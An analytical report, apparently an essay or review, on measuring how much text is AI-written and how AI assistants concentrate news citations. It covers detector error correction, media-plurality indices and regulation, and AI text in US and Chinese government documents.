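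General-purpose models have recently become good at detecting AI-written text too. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked models who had written each of about 36,000 documents. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon identified 97 percent of the fully AI-written texts and wrongly flagged one of the 9,687 human-written ones.

Detectors do worse when a model is asked to imitate a particular person's writing. Epoch AI, a research institute, gave three models samples of 99 authors' work and asked for new pieces in the same style. Three commercial detectors missed 10 to 18 percent of the imitations, and about a quarter or more of those in scientific writing. They caught nearly everything the same models wrote from a short, plain prompt. The estimates could be too low if many people ask AI to imitate their own writing.

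Detectors disagree most about texts with mixed authorship. Visokay and colleagues tested two detectors on essays and scientific texts that people had written with a model's help. Pangram's open model flagged 94 percent of the texts as AI-written, while Binoculars flagged 34 percent. People don't agree on how much editing turns a human text into an AI text, so neither figure is simply wrong. One benchmark that Desai and colleagues used counts a text as AI-written even when a model has changed only about 2 percent of its words.

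### Correcting for errors

A detector's false-positive rate is the share of human texts that it flags as AI, and its false-negative rate is the share of AI texts that it misses. The share of a collection that it flags is

observed share = true share × (1 − false-negative rate) + (1 − true share) × false-positive rate

Solving for the true share gives

true share = (observed share − false-positive rate) ÷ (1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate)

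Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025) gives a false-positive rate of 4.2 percent and a false-negative rate of 0.6 percent for Surfer, the detector used in an earlier Graphite study. If Surfer flagged 35 percent of a collection, the true share would be (35 − 4.2) ÷ (100 − 4.2 − 0.6), or about 32 percent. If it flagged 5 percent, the true share would be under 1 percent, and people would have written more than four-fifths of the flagged texts. Estimates of small shares also depend heavily on the exact false-positive rate. If that rate were 3 percent instead of 4.2, flagging 5 percent of the collection would imply a true share of about 2 percent.

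Error rates measured on one kind of text may not apply to another. Visokay and colleagues set Pangram's open model to flag 1 percent of the human texts in a standard test set. On real web pages from before 2022, it flagged 4.5 percent of English pages and 28.5 percent of pages that mixed English with another language. To check whether some of these pages were early AI text, they ran 20,100 old pages through Pangram's commercial detector. It flagged two, neither of which the open model had flagged. The open model's flags were almost certainly mistakes, perhaps set off by website templates.

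The false-negative rate is harder to measure because nobody has a large set of ordinary web pages known to be AI-written. Visokay and colleagues had to use benchmarks, on which the open model caught about 73 percent of fully AI-written English text but only 36 percent of AI text in other languages. Their estimate therefore counts each non-English AI page the model catches as nearly three. The non-English benchmark contains text from 2023-era models. If the open model catches more than 36 percent of today's non-English AI text, their figure of 17 percent for non-English pages is too high.

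The study's 95 percent range for AI's share of all pages, 22.9 to 24.4 percent, is probably too narrow. Its method can't fully distinguish a rise in AI text from an improvement in the detector's ability to catch newer models, so the study had to assume that any such improvement was small. It also used Binoculars as a second detector on English and bilingual pages, but by the study's own calculations Binoculars flagged human and AI web pages at almost the same rate, so nearly all the information came from Pangram.

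Correcting for detector errors closes little of the gap between Pew's 10 percent and Visokay and colleagues' 33 percent for English pages. Pew's version of the detector flagged about 1 percent of pages from before ChatGPT. If it also missed 27 percent of AI pages, the corrected share would be about 13 percent. For the corrected share to reach 33 percent, the detector would have to miss more than 70 percent of AI pages. That seems unlikely, because Pew got a similar total from Pangram's commercial model.

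Some of the gap probably comes from which pages each team included. Visokay and colleagues left out pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text, which made up about two-fifths of the archive, and Pew describes no such minimum. If none of the excluded pages contained AI text, the 33 percent figure would fall to about 19 percent of all English pages. Visokay and colleagues also removed menus and other standard text before running the detector, and used a cut-off that flagged more pages. Running both methods on the same pages would show how much each choice matters.

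Pangram's detectors contributed to every estimate in the table, so the estimates could share the same errors. Pangram employees also helped write the newspaper study. Graphite's study is the best check, since it averaged Pangram with two competing detectors, GPTZero and Copyleaks, and all three showed a similar trend. The detectors' error rates were also low enough that correcting for them barely changes Graphite's estimate of 50 percent.

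### Counting words instead of documents

Researchers can also estimate AI's share of a collection without classifying any single document. Visokay and colleagues describe how Liang and colleagues did this for scientific papers, using changes in word frequencies. Suppose a word appears in 1 percent of the abstracts people wrote before ChatGPT, and in 11 percent of abstracts that a model writes on the same topics. If it appears in 3 percent of this year's abstracts, AI's share α satisfies

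3 = 11 × α + 1 × (1 − α)

so α is 0.2, or 20 percent. In practice researchers combine many words, because any one of them might come into fashion for other reasons. This method has the advantage that it doesn't accuse any particular author.

However, the words typical of AI writing change as models change. Bestvater and colleagues counted 27 such words and phrases, including "delve" and "tapestry", on pages published since ChatGPT's release. Their frequency rose from 12 per 10,000 words in early 2023 to 26 a year later, and was still 26 in 2026. Yet the share of .com pages that the detector flagged rose from 3.8 to 9.4 percent between early 2024 and 2026. Anyone relying on the word list would have concluded that AI writing stopped growing in early 2024. Em dashes, by contrast, stayed at about 5 per 10,000 words until 2024 and then doubled.

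Word counts also can't show whether people have started to write like AI. "Delve" would become more common if people picked it up from chatbots, but also if their own writing stayed the same and they published more AI text.

Dolezal and colleagues looked for convergence across the web as a whole. New websites were more similar in meaning in months when AI's share of them was higher, with a correlation of 0.47. AI-written sites were also 33 percent more similar to one another than human-written ones were. But AI's share rose through most of the period, so something else that changed over those years could have produced the correlation. The AI-written sites might also resemble one another because companies use AI for a narrow range of commercial topics.

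Researchers found no significant convergence in style, although 83 percent of the Americans they surveyed leaned towards believing that individual styles were disappearing. They measured similarity in style by how many three-character sequences two texts share, which could easily miss a change in tone or sentence structure.

Researchers could test whether people are adopting AI's wording by checking whether words AI overuses have spread faster than their synonyms since 2022. They would need language that certainly came from people, such as unscripted conversation or handwritten exams. The answer would also affect estimates of how much text is AI-written, because researchers measure detectors' false positives on text from before ChatGPT. If people now write more like AI, detectors wrongly flag more human writing than those tests suggest.

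### From pages to readers

Visokay and colleagues grouped websites by how many important sites link to them. In the top group, which includes Wikimedia and the European Union's site, 11.6 percent of pages contained AI text, compared with 27.5 percent in the bottom group. The two least-linked groups, which include the sites of a Swedish rabbit breeder and a dog-walking service in Louisville, accounted for 79 percent of the growth in AI text since 2021.

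One way to estimate how much AI text people read is to weight pages by PageRank, the chance that someone who clicks links at random ends up on a given site. The published figures for each group imply that AI text would make up very roughly 15 to 21 percent of such a person's reading, compared with 24 percent of pages. But real readers don't click at random, and they spend much of their time on social media and in apps that Common Crawl can't reach. In a separate study, Graphite found that AI-written articles largely don't appear in Google or ChatGPT. It suspects that they get less traffic than human-written ones but hasn't measured this.

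Newspapers show a similar pattern. Russell and colleagues flagged AI use in 9.3 percent of articles at papers with a print circulation below 100,000, but only 1.7 percent at larger ones. The gap narrows to 8.5 versus 5.0 percent when every newspaper counts equally. The circulation figures are mostly from 2019 and cover about half of the newspapers, so the real difference could be larger or smaller. Suppose one paper sells 200,000 copies and uses AI in 2 percent of its articles, while ten papers sell 5,000 copies each and use it in 9 percent. If all eleven publish the same number of articles, AI is used in 8.4 percent of them, but only 3.4 percent when articles are weighted by copies sold.

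The newspaper figures are unlikely to be mostly false alarms. Russell and colleagues ran the same detector on 5,029 opinion pieces from before December 2022, and it flagged five. The articles behind the newspaper figures are from the summer of 2025, and AI's share of web pages has grown considerably since then, so its share of newspaper articles is probably higher now.

The share of articles flagged as AI-written varied more by owner than by newspaper size. The detector flagged over 15 percent of articles from the chains Boone Newsmedia and CherryRoad Media, but under 1 percent from Hearst. One chain's policy can thus change the text in many local papers at once. Readers would rarely know, since only seven of 200 sampled flagged articles, each from a different newspaper, disclosed that the author had used AI. The influence of AI text also depends on its topic. Advance Publications used AI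 for 81 percent of its weather reports, which leave little room for opinion.

AI text can also reach readers through articles that a person wrote. Russell and colleagues describe a story in the *Calexico Chronicle* that the detector classified as human-written, apart from a quotation that looked AI-generated. The reporter had probably been sent the quotation in that form. Nearly half of press releases contain AI text, so this could happen often.

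Pages with few readers may still have some influence, because developers train new models on web crawls, and those pages could affect what a chatbot later tells many people. However, developers filter their data, and nobody outside the companies knows which pages they keep.

### Whose views, and whose model?

Russell and colleagues flagged AI use in 4.6 percent of opinion pieces at three leading American newspapers in the summer of 2025, compared with 0.7 percent of news articles. Guest writers, including senators and chief executives, used AI far more than staff columnists did. But a senator who dictates an argument and has a chatbot tidy it up is presumably still making their own argument. In Dahl's terms, the chatbot's influence depends on what the piece would have argued without it, so that influence could be zero even if the detector flags every sentence.

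People also write up AI ideas in their own words. For *IdeaLens* (2026), people wrote 50 stories this way from the outline of a story by an AI model. Three detectors that analyse prose caught 0 to 8 percent of them. A detector trained to recognise AI ideas caught 68 percent, and Desai and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 recognised 98 percent. The web and newspaper studies all measured prose, so they missed any article whose author got the argument from a chatbot and wrote it up unaided. Applying an idea detector to a random sample of web pages would be useful, though a detector tested on 50 stories might do much worse on product reviews or political commentary.

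None of the totals shows which company's model wrote the text. Half of all new articles could come from one model or from fifty, and only the first would fit the worry about a few powerful actors. Desai and colleagues tested whether models can identify the developer from the text alone, using stories, news and opinion pieces by 34 models from 11 developers. Fable 5.2 named the right developer for nearly all texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models, but for only 35 percent of texts from the other eight developers' models.

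Errors of this kind would make the market look more concentrated than it is. Suppose those three companies' models each write 25 percent of AI text and five smaller developers' models write 5 percent each, for an HHI of 2,000. If a detector recognised 35 percent of the smaller developers' text and credited the rest equally to Anthropic and OpenAI, the measured HHI would be about 2,800.

Some of the misattributions may reflect real similarities between models. The three best detectors in the test attributed at least 89 percent of texts by Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, to Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic has accused Moonshot of training its models on Claude's output, which could have passed on Claude's style. If the worry is that millions of people are reading the same phrases and habits of argument, it may make more sense to count Kimi's texts with Claude's than separately.

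## Do AI assistants concentrate the news that people reach?

An AI assistant can affect the news people get through the outlets it cites and the facts it includes in its answers. AI assistants cite a narrower set of outlets than people visit. *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (Carragher and Carley, 2026) compared the citations of five AI systems with web traffic and found that citations were 1.23 to 2.08 times as concentrated as traffic in the median country, depending on the system. It is much less clear whether AI has narrowed what people read, because only about one person in ten uses a chatbot for news in a given week, and users don't click most of the cited links.

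### Outlets, owners and attention

Counting outlets makes a news market look more diverse than it is when one company owns several of them. Suppose five websites each get 20 percent of a country's news traffic. If one company owns two of them, the HHI is 2,000 by outlet but 2,800 by owner. In Carragher and Carley's data, the HHI by owner was typically 1.30 times the HHI by outlet.

The media economist Eli Noam wanted an index that also reflected how many independent voices the public can choose from. The Noam index divides the HHI by the square root of the number of owners, n:

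Noam index = HHI ÷ √n

The adjustment can reverse a comparison. Carragher and Carley identified 215 owners in the United Kingdom, with an HHI of 1,877, and 26 in Türkiye, with an HHI of 1,360. The United Kingdom is more concentrated by the HHI, but its Noam index is 128, compared with 267 for Türkiye. But most of those British owners may have hardly any readers, and Noam's original proposal counted only owners with at least 1 percent of the market, according to the broadcasting trade publication RBR. If 15 owners in each country passed that threshold, the United Kingdom would have the higher Noam index, at 485 compared with 351 for Türkiye.

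Neither index shows whether an outlet's audience has other sources of news. The economist Andrea Prat addressed this by measuring each person's attention separately. Someone who follows four sources equally gives each a quarter of their attention, and a source's attention share is the average fraction it receives across all voters.

In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Measuring and Protecting Media Plurality in the Digital Age*, Prat imagines a country of 20 million people with two television channels. Ten million people get all their news from the first channel. Five million split their time equally between the second channel and a newspaper, and the other five million split theirs equally among the second channel and three other sources. Each channel has 10 million viewers, so they would tie in the ratings. But the first channel's attention share is 50 percent and the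 second's is 18.75 percent. If the second channel hid a scandal, its viewers could learn about it elsewhere.

### How much a biased owner could change an election

Prat (2015), in *Media Power*, used attention shares to calculate the most that a biased media owner could do to an election. In the model, a fraction σ of honest news items favour the better of two candidates. An owner with attention share a wants the other candidate to win, and publishes only items that favour that candidate. In the simplest version, each voter remembers one item, picked at random from the sources they follow, and votes for whichever candidate it favours. The better candidate's share of the vote is then

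(1 − a) × σ

and the owner succeeds if this is below one half. With honest coverage, the better candidate would have led by σ − (1 − σ), or 2σ − 1. The largest lead that the owner can overturn is therefore

power = a ÷ (1 − a), up to a maximum of 1

An owner with 18 percent of attention has a power of 0.18 ÷ 0.82, or 0.22. This means it could defeat a candidate who would otherwise have won by 22 percentage points, 61 percent to 39, because the candidate's share would fall to 0.82 × 61, or 50 percent. Using a 2012 survey of Americans, Prat also estimated 22 points for News Corp, followed by 15 for Comcast and 12 for Time Warner. Yet the HHI was only 545 for American radio, 253 for television stations and 191 for daily newspapers, since many companies supplied news even though most voters followed only a few of them.

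These figures are upper limits on Dahl's M, not estimates of it, because Prat assumed that the owner cares only about winning, that voters don't notice the bias, and that nobody switches to another source. Allowing some groups of voters to remember more news than others roughly doubles the figures. Prat also did a more realistic calculation based on research into how many votes Fox News had changed. It treated 91 percent of voters as immune to manipulation and gave News Corp a 9 percent chance of swinging a presidential election. The ranking of companies hardly changed between versions, so the index is better for comparing owners than for predicting elections.

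### How a regulator tests for plurality

Regulators who assess media mergers look at more than one number. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, explains in *Measuring media plurality* that it counts the available news sources and surveys people to find out how many people each source reaches and how many sources people use. Since nobody can measure an outlet's impact on opinion directly, Ofcom uses proxies such as how much people trust the outlet and how important they consider it. It also considers factors that can't be expressed as a statistic, such as who controls an outlet's editors.

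Ofcom's main measure of consumption is the share of reference, which counts every use of a source equally. Suppose one person uses the BBC and ITV once a week each, and another uses only ITV, once a week. ITV has two of the three uses, so its share of reference is 67 percent. Its attention share is 75 percent, the average of its 50 percent share of the first person's use and its 100 percent share of the second's. In 2022 Ofcom proposed adding attention shares to its tests because they give more weight to people who depend on a single source.

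Regulators can clear a deal when it barely changes these shares. When the owner of the *Daily Mail* bought the *i* newspaper, its share of reference rose from 3.57 to 3.63 percent, and Ofcom had no serious concerns. Larger shares need more interpretation. In 2017 Rupert Murdoch's 21st Century Fox tried to buy the rest of Sky. The European Commission found no competition problem, but the UK's competition authority concluded that the deal could harm the public interest. It calculated that Sky and Murdoch's newspapers would together have about 10 percent of the country's news attention, the third-largest share after the BBC and ITN. The authority treated the BBC differently partly because the BBC has special obligations to be impartial.

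The test is still in use. In February 2026 the UK government told Parliament that the *Daily Mail*'s owner might reduce the range of views in British news media by buying the *Telegraph*. According to Ofcom's page on the *Public interest test on the potential merger situation*, Ofcom sent the government its advice by 21 April and left the minister to decide whether to publish it.

British rules are inconsistent about companies that pass on news produced by others. Ofcom's survey counts them as news providers. By Ofcom's figures, the BBC reaches 67 percent of adults, Meta 39 percent, and Google and ITV 34 percent each. If someone reads a BBC article in Apple News, the survey may credit the BBC, Apple or both, depending on what the person remembers. Ofcom has considered asking separately whose journalism people read and which service led them to it.

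The merger test, by contrast, leaves these services out. A 2025 order amending the Enterprise Act extended the test from newspapers to "news media", which includes online publications. But the UK government's *Consultation on updating the media mergers regime* explained that social networks and aggregators such as Google News would not qualify because they lack editorial control. A publisher has editorial control if it is responsible for the content, how it is presented and the decision to first publish it.

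### Comparing citations with traffic

To measure ownership across countries, Carragher and Carley collected 25,631 news websites from Wikipedia and its database, Wikidata. They removed sites that had no measurable traffic, didn't mainly provide news or had no identifiable owner, which left 9,761. They weighted each remaining site by its estimated visits. Excluding large platforms, which didn't belong in the sample, reduced the American HHI by a factor of four.

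They calculated concentration for the 77 countries with at least five identified owners. In the 42 countries with the best data, the median HHI was 1,715, equivalent to about six equal-sized owners, and the four largest owners had 72 percent of traffic. CMPF, a research centre on media pluralism, cites a study that classifies concentration as undesirable once the top four owners' share exceeds 50 percent. By that standard, the typical national news market was already too concentrated, even without any effect from AI.

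Across 55 countries, journalists reported more pressure from owners where the largest owner had a bigger share of traffic, with a correlation of 0.36. Concentration by outlet had no significant relationship with this pressure, so it seems to matter who owns the outlets.

Carragher and Carley took citation data from Ahrefs, a marketing company that records which websites AI systems cite when they answer questions from Google's "People also ask" feature. They divided the HHI of these citations by the HHI of traffic to the same outlets or owners. This ratio, citation amplification, is 1 if citations are as concentrated as traffic. The table shows the median ratio across countries.

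| AI system | Amplification by outlet | Countries above 1 | Amplification by owner | Countries above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 2.08 | 65 of 76 | 1.79 | 47 of 53 |
| Copilot | 1.60 | 59 of 76 | 1.33 | 42 of 54 |
| Google AI Overviews | 1.57 | 60 of 76 | 1.34 | 39 of 54 |
| ChatGPT | 1.35 | 61 of 76 | 1.33 | 41 of 54 |
| Grok | 1.23 | 51 of 76 | 1.11 | 35 of 54 |

Google AI Overviews are AI-written summaries that appear above ordinary search results. If traffic in a country is as concentrated as in a market with six equal owners, an amplification of 1.34 means citations are as concentrated as in a market with about 4.5 equal owners.

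Popularity only partly explains which outlets the AI systems cite. The most-cited outlet was also the most-visited one in only 21 of 76 countries. Carragher and Carley ranked outlets by how often each system cited them, and the median correlation between two systems' rankings was 0.65. If the systems shared only a preference for popular outlets, the correlation should have been about 0.26. The systems may rely on similar search indexes, or prefer the same kinds of pages, such as those that explain a topic clearly or don't require a subscription. Carragher and Carley are probably right that readers would get more diversity by consulting several assistants, but the high correlation suggests that each extra assistant would add less than if the systems chose outlets independently.

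### Could the method have produced the result?

Small samples make citations look more concentrated than they are. On a scale from 0 to 1, the HHI is the chance that two citations picked at random go to the same owner. In a sample of n citations, there is a 1/n chance of picking the very same citation twice, which always counts as a match. On average, therefore,

measured HHI = true HHI + (1 − true HHI) ÷ n

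If the true HHI is 0.10, an audit of 50 citations will on average measure 0.10 + 0.90 ÷ 50, or 0.118. Traffic estimates cover far more visits, so they have almost no error of this kind. An assistant that cited owners exactly in proportion to their traffic would appear to have an amplification of 1.18.

This could matter for AI Search Arena, the second dataset that Carragher and Carley used, which contains questions that real users asked AI systems with web search. It gave a similar overall result, with outlet-level amplification of 1.60 to 1.76. But the owner-level figure for Perplexity was only 1.19, about what 50 citations per country could produce by chance. Carragher and Carley warn that this dataset is too small for firm statistical claims. Sampling error should matter much less for countries with thousands of citations. An analyst can remove its average effect by calculating (n × measured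 HHI − 1) ÷ (n − 1). In the example, this gives (50 × 0.118 − 1) ÷ 49, or 0.10. The correction assumes independent citations, so it would be too small if a single answer often cited the same owner several times.

Sampling error could also affect a second finding, that AI amplifies concentration most in countries where traffic is least concentrated. With 50 citations, a true HHI of 0.10 is overestimated by 18 percent, but a true HHI of 0.40 by only 3 percent. The same pattern would therefore appear even if the assistants treated every country alike. Errors in the traffic data could have a similar effect, because underestimating the traffic HHI makes the ratio too high.

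Traffic may not be the best baseline either. It includes people who go straight to a newspaper's site, whereas AI citations come from answers to particular questions. A newspaper with a good health section might get many citations because people ask about health, even if most of its readers come for the football. AI systems also cite only a few sources per answer, so an outlet that is always the fourth-best match might never appear. Ordinary search engines share some of these features, so comparing AI citations with search results for the same questions would show how much of the concentration is due to AI.

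A less serious objection is that the questions from Ahrefs are mostly in English. This favours English-language outlets, which made up 27 percent of the websites and received 40 percent of the traffic but 62 percent of the citations. But when Carragher and Carley kept only English-language outlets, the average owner-level amplification was still 1.38, the same as for all outlets.

The ownership data are incomplete, particularly for small outlets. Only 1,653 of the 4,584 cited websites had an identified owner, and leaving out small owners tends to exaggerate concentration. In the United States, the recorded owner matched an independent directory for 73.5 percent of the websites that appeared in both, though the matching websites received 91.9 percent of the traffic. Most mismatches came from recent sales that Wikipedia's editors hadn't recorded. These problems make the owner-level figures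 less reliable but don't affect the outlet-level figures, which don't use ownership data.

AI citations are probably more concentrated than traffic, since the five systems and both datasets all show a difference in that direction. The size of the difference is much less certain, as is how much of it is due to AI rather than to search in general.

### State media and the language of the question

A government could influence AI answers without controlling an AI company if assistants relied on its state media. Carragher and Carley found no sign of this for questions in English. For questions in a country's own language, AI systems cited its state-controlled outlets 1.65 times as often as commercial outlets with the same traffic. State-controlled media received 16.7 percent of citations to the country's outlets for these questions, compared with 6.0 percent for questions in English.

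The preference for state media comes mainly from Russia and China, which account for 391 of the 426 state-media citations in the ten countries with the most data. Questions in Russian led to 5.3 times as many citations of Russian state media as questions in English, and questions in Mandarin led to 2.5 times as many citations of Chinese state media. Some of the other figures are based on very little data. Ukraine's state media appear to receive 87 times as many citations as their traffic would predict, but that ratio comes from a single citation when the traffic predicted almost none. When every country was weighted equally, the preference was not statistically significant.

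In Russia, AI systems cited state media more heavily only in comparison with large commercial outlets. State media received 29 percent of traffic but 22 percent of citations, and the systems cited large commercial outlets even less relative to their traffic. In China, by contrast, state media received 37 percent more citations than their traffic would predict.

The difference may come from what people ask about rather than the language they use. Someone who asks about Russia in Russian may want to know about a local road closure, while someone who asks in English may want to know about the war in Ukraine. To separate the two explanations, researchers could translate the same questions into several languages and compare the citations. Carragher and Carley do point to related evidence from Waight and colleagues (2026), who found that language models tend to give more favourable answers about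 a government with little press freedom when people use its country's language.

### Who gets news from AI, and who clicks

In the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), 10 percent of people across dozens of countries said they used chatbots for news each week, up from 7 percent a year earlier. Only 1 percent called AI their main source of news. Tobitt (2026) reports in *Publishing trends for 2026* that use didn't grow in the United Kingdom or the United States.

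People who use chatbots for news tend to have many other sources. Among the keenest news consumers, 18 percent used chatbots for news weekly, compared with 7 percent of those who get news once a day. By Prat's reasoning, this limits AI's influence, because a person with many sources gives each of them less attention. It also makes the number of users a poor measure of how many people rely on AI for news.

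People also ask chatbots about the news and its sources. Among those who used chatbots for news, 42 percent asked follow-up questions and 33 percent asked whether a news source was reliable. If a chatbot persuades someone to stop trusting a newspaper, it affects how that person treats everything the newspaper publishes. An attention share would miss this effect because it counts only the time spent with the chatbot.

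Surveys suggest that people read the articles behind an AI answer much more often than click data do. In the 27 countries where the Reuters Institute asked about this, 9 percent of people used chatbots for news and 4 percent said they always or often clicked through to the original source, which is more than two in five of those users. But Carragher and Carley cite a 2026 study by Agarwal and Sen, based on a field experiment with Google AI Overviews, for an estimate that people click on only about one AI citation in twenty. People probably exaggerate how often they click, but both figures could also be correct, because someone who sees 20 links a day and opens one might well say that they often click through.

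Readers who trust an AI assistant's answer may absorb an outlet's version of events without visiting its website, so citations may be a better measure than clicks of whose reporting shapes opinion. Clicks are a better measure of whether an outlet can keep paying reporters, because outlets earn money from visits.

An HHI can't show that every publisher is losing visitors, because it depends only on shares. If all outlets lose half their traffic, it stays the same. But AI could make traffic more concentrated by reducing clicks even if it cited outlets perfectly fairly. Suppose a large publisher gets 60 visits, 20 percent of them from search, and four small publishers get 10 visits each, 70 percent of them from search. AI summaries then halve everyone's search traffic:

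| | Visits before | Visits after | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large publisher | 60 | 54 | 60% | 67.5% |
| Each small publisher | 10 | 6.5 | 10% | 8.1% |
| HHI | | | 4,000 | 4,820 |

The HHI rises by about 20 percent because the small publishers depended more on search. In a policy brief, the think tank interface expects the losses to fall unevenly in roughly this way, with the greatest risk to smaller outlets and those that depend on advertising. To detect this, analysts would need each publisher's total traffic and its breakdown by source, but publishers rarely release that data.

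According to the Reuters Institute, by March 2026 Google had introduced AI Overviews in every country the institute surveyed except France. Researchers could therefore compare changes in search traffic to news sites in France and in neighbouring countries. The French traffic would estimate Dahl's p₂, provided that nothing else affected French news sites differently over the same period.

### AI Overviews and the Paramount merger

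On 6 October 2026, Paramount Skydance bought Warner Bros. Discovery for more than $110 billion, which put CBS News and CNN under one owner. Carragher and Carley calculate that combining the two companies' outlets raises the American HHI for news traffic by 9.9 percent. They also calculate that the HHI would rise by 33.3 percent, 3.4 times as much as from the merger, if all search traffic to news sites passed through Google AI Overviews and people's attention followed the citations. If the United States started with the equivalent of ten equal-sized owners, the merger would reduce that to about nine and the AI scenario to seven and a half.

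Unlike the merger, which has happened, the scenario is an extreme case. According to the Reuters Institute, Google currently restricts AI Overviews for searches about breaking news and shows links to news stories instead. People also often reach news without using search. When Ofcom analysed the browsing of 13,000 people in Britain in 2021, 49 percent of their visits to news articles were direct, and 28 percent came through search engines, social media and other intermediaries combined.

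A partial shift towards AI could even make traffic less concentrated. Suppose four owners have 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent of traffic, for an HHI of 3,000, while an assistant gives them 10, 20, 20 and 50 percent of its citations, for an HHI of 3,400. If half of all traffic followed the citations, the owners' shares would be 25, 25, 20 and 30 percent, and the HHI would fall to 2,550. It falls because the assistant most often cites the owner that had the fewest visitors. Such cases may not be rare, since the most-cited outlet often differs from the most-visited one. In Carragher and Carley's scenario, concentration did not rise in 18 of 67 countries.

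The two changes also give people different kinds of power. After the merger, one company can appoint the editors of both CBS News and CNN, close either newsroom or tell both to drop a story. When an assistant cites CNN more often, CNN's owner reaches more people but gains no control over its competitors. Google, however, could change which outlets receive attention by updating its software. Neither percentage measures this power, because the calculation assigns all the attention to the cited outlets.

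### Should the assistant count as a media owner?

Prat treated the news aggregators Google News and Yahoo News as sources in their own right, reasoning that a company free to change its algorithm has the same ability to affect reporting as any other news source. This argument is stronger for an AI assistant because an aggregator shows a newspaper's own headline, while an assistant can leave out the most important paragraph, and few readers will open the article and notice.

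There are also good reasons to treat assistants differently. An assistant depends on journalists to discover most of the news, so a publisher that slants its reporting can influence the assistant's answers. Users also partly control what they get, since they choose the questions and can ask for other views. Prat raised a similar problem with Facebook, where the stories people see depend on their own and their friends' choices as well as on the algorithm.

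The choice can change the result completely. Suppose four publishers have attention shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent. People then start to spend 30 percent of their news time with one assistant, which takes 50, 30, 15 and 5 percent of its material from the four publishers. An analyst could credit that time to the publishers or to the assistant:

| | Before the assistant | Credited to publishers | Credited to the assistant |
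|---|---|---|---|
| Largest publisher's attention share | 40% | 43% | 28% |
| Assistant's attention share | 0% | 0% | 30% |
| HHI | 3,000 | 3,164 | 2,370 |
| Largest publisher's power (Prat) | 67 points | 75 points | 39 points |
| Assistant's power (Prat) | 0 points | 0 points | 43 points |

The market becomes slightly more concentrated if publishers are credited with the news that people reach through the assistant. If the assistant counts as an owner instead, the HHI falls by 21 percent, because the assistant is a fifth competitor. A regulator who looked only at the HHI might welcome the extra competition, even though the assistant would have more potential power over elections than any publisher. In the worst case, it could overturn a lead of 43 points.

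Neither method is right for every purpose, because the publisher and the assistant can both distort the same story. Ofcom's idea of asking separate questions would avoid having to choose. One set of figures would show that the largest publisher produces 43 percent of the news people consume, and the other that 30 percent of that news reaches them through the assistant. The second set should also group services by owner. Google runs both Gemini and AI Overviews, so counting them separately would understate its share, just as counting outlets separately understates a newspaper chain's.

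Assistants' real attention shares are still far below 30 percent. If 10 percent of people use chatbots for news and each splits their attention equally between chatbots and four other sources, all chatbots together have about 2 percent of attention. In Prat's model, a company that owned them all could overturn a lead of only about 2 points. This estimate leaves out AI summaries in search results, which people may read without thinking of them as a news source.

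British merger law would probably not cover an assistant even if its share grew much larger. Its operator arguably has editorial control over the answers, since nobody else published them first, but the government's definition also excludes publications that include news only incidentally, and most people use general-purpose assistants mainly for other things. The plurality test also applies only to mergers, so the government would have no deal to review if an assistant gained half of the country's news audience simply because people liked it.

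## Can public records show how far governments depend on AI and its suppliers?

Public records show that some government bodies in the United States and China now use AI to write documents, and that US agencies rely heavily on contractors for the AI they have fully deployed. The records are much less useful for identifying whose model an agency depends on, and they almost never show what officials would have decided without AI.

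### AI text in government documents

In *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive*, Atkinson and O'Bryan (2026) used documents that governments publish to estimate how much they use AI. They collected 3,068 documents from ten US and Chinese government-related sources. The documents date from 2021, before ChatGPT, and from 2024 to 25 April 2026. They used the Pangram detector to estimate what fraction of each document AI had written.

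In 2021 the average was at or near zero for every source. By 2026 it was 5 percent for the American sources (95 percent confidence interval: 1 to 11 percent) and 7 percent for the Chinese ones (2 to 12 percent). These intervals overlap too much to show that either government uses more AI than the other.

| Source | Country | Documents in 2026 | Average share flagged | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
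| *PLA Daily* (army newspaper), commentary | China | 100 | 14% | 9–21% |
| Cyberspace Administration | China | 100 | 13% | 7–19% |
| Ministry of Science and Technology | China | 42 | 11% | 2–21% |
| *Military Review* (army journal) | US | 35 | 10% | 4–17% |
| News from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency | US | 13 | 8% | 0–20% |
| Federal Register, AI-related documents | US | 86 | 1% | 0–3% |
| State Council, AI-related documents | China | 19 | 1% | 0–2% |
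| Official commentary on AI-related policy | China | 100 | 1% | 0–2% |
| Other ministries, AI-related documents | China | 65 | 0% | 0–1% |
| White House science office | US | 5 | 0% | 0–0% |

Only the first four sources have a statistically significant signal, meaning the interval excludes zero. The national averages give every source equal weight, so DARPA's 13 documents count as much as the 86 from the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. Adding one US source with no AI text would lower the US average from about 5 to 4 percent.

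The White House science office's result of zero AI text is weaker evidence than its interval suggests, because it rests on only five documents. If one in five of the office's documents contained AI text, a random sample of five would still include none of them 33 percent of the time (0.8⁵). The interval has no width because the method repeatedly resamples the same five documents, which all scored zero, so every resample also averages zero.

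Atkinson and O'Bryan point out that the American signal comes from publications downstream of policy, such as officers' essays and write-ups of research programmes, while the sources closest to AI policy show almost none. In China the pattern is closer to the reverse, with more of the signal coming from bodies close to policy, such as the Cyberspace Administration, which writes many of the country's rules on generative AI, and the science ministry, which runs national science policy.

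This contrast may be more about which institutions publish AI text than about what kinds of documents contain it. The paper reproduces two heavily flagged Cyberspace Administration texts, and both are commentaries on rules already issued. The State Council's policy documents have about 1 percent AI text, much like the Federal Register. So the Chinese AI text may also mostly explain decisions already made, though it comes from offices closer to power.

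Pangram helped fund the study, and independent evidence of how well its detector works in Chinese is limited. The clean results for 2021 make false alarms an unlikely explanation, but they can't show how much Chinese AI text the detector misses.

As with opinion pieces, the presence or absence of AI text in an official document doesn't show whether AI influenced the decision. Graham (2026), in *VA watchdog uses AI to help compile healthcare facility audits*, reports that the inspector general of the Department of Veterans Affairs uses Microsoft's Copilot Chat to review interview transcripts and other inspection evidence. If the chatbot overlooked a complaint, the report could omit the problem even if a person wrote every word.

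Atkinson and O'Bryan therefore suggest using the scores to decide where to look more closely. If an agency's share of AI text jumped, researchers could interview its staff or search its contracts.

### Counting official uses of AI

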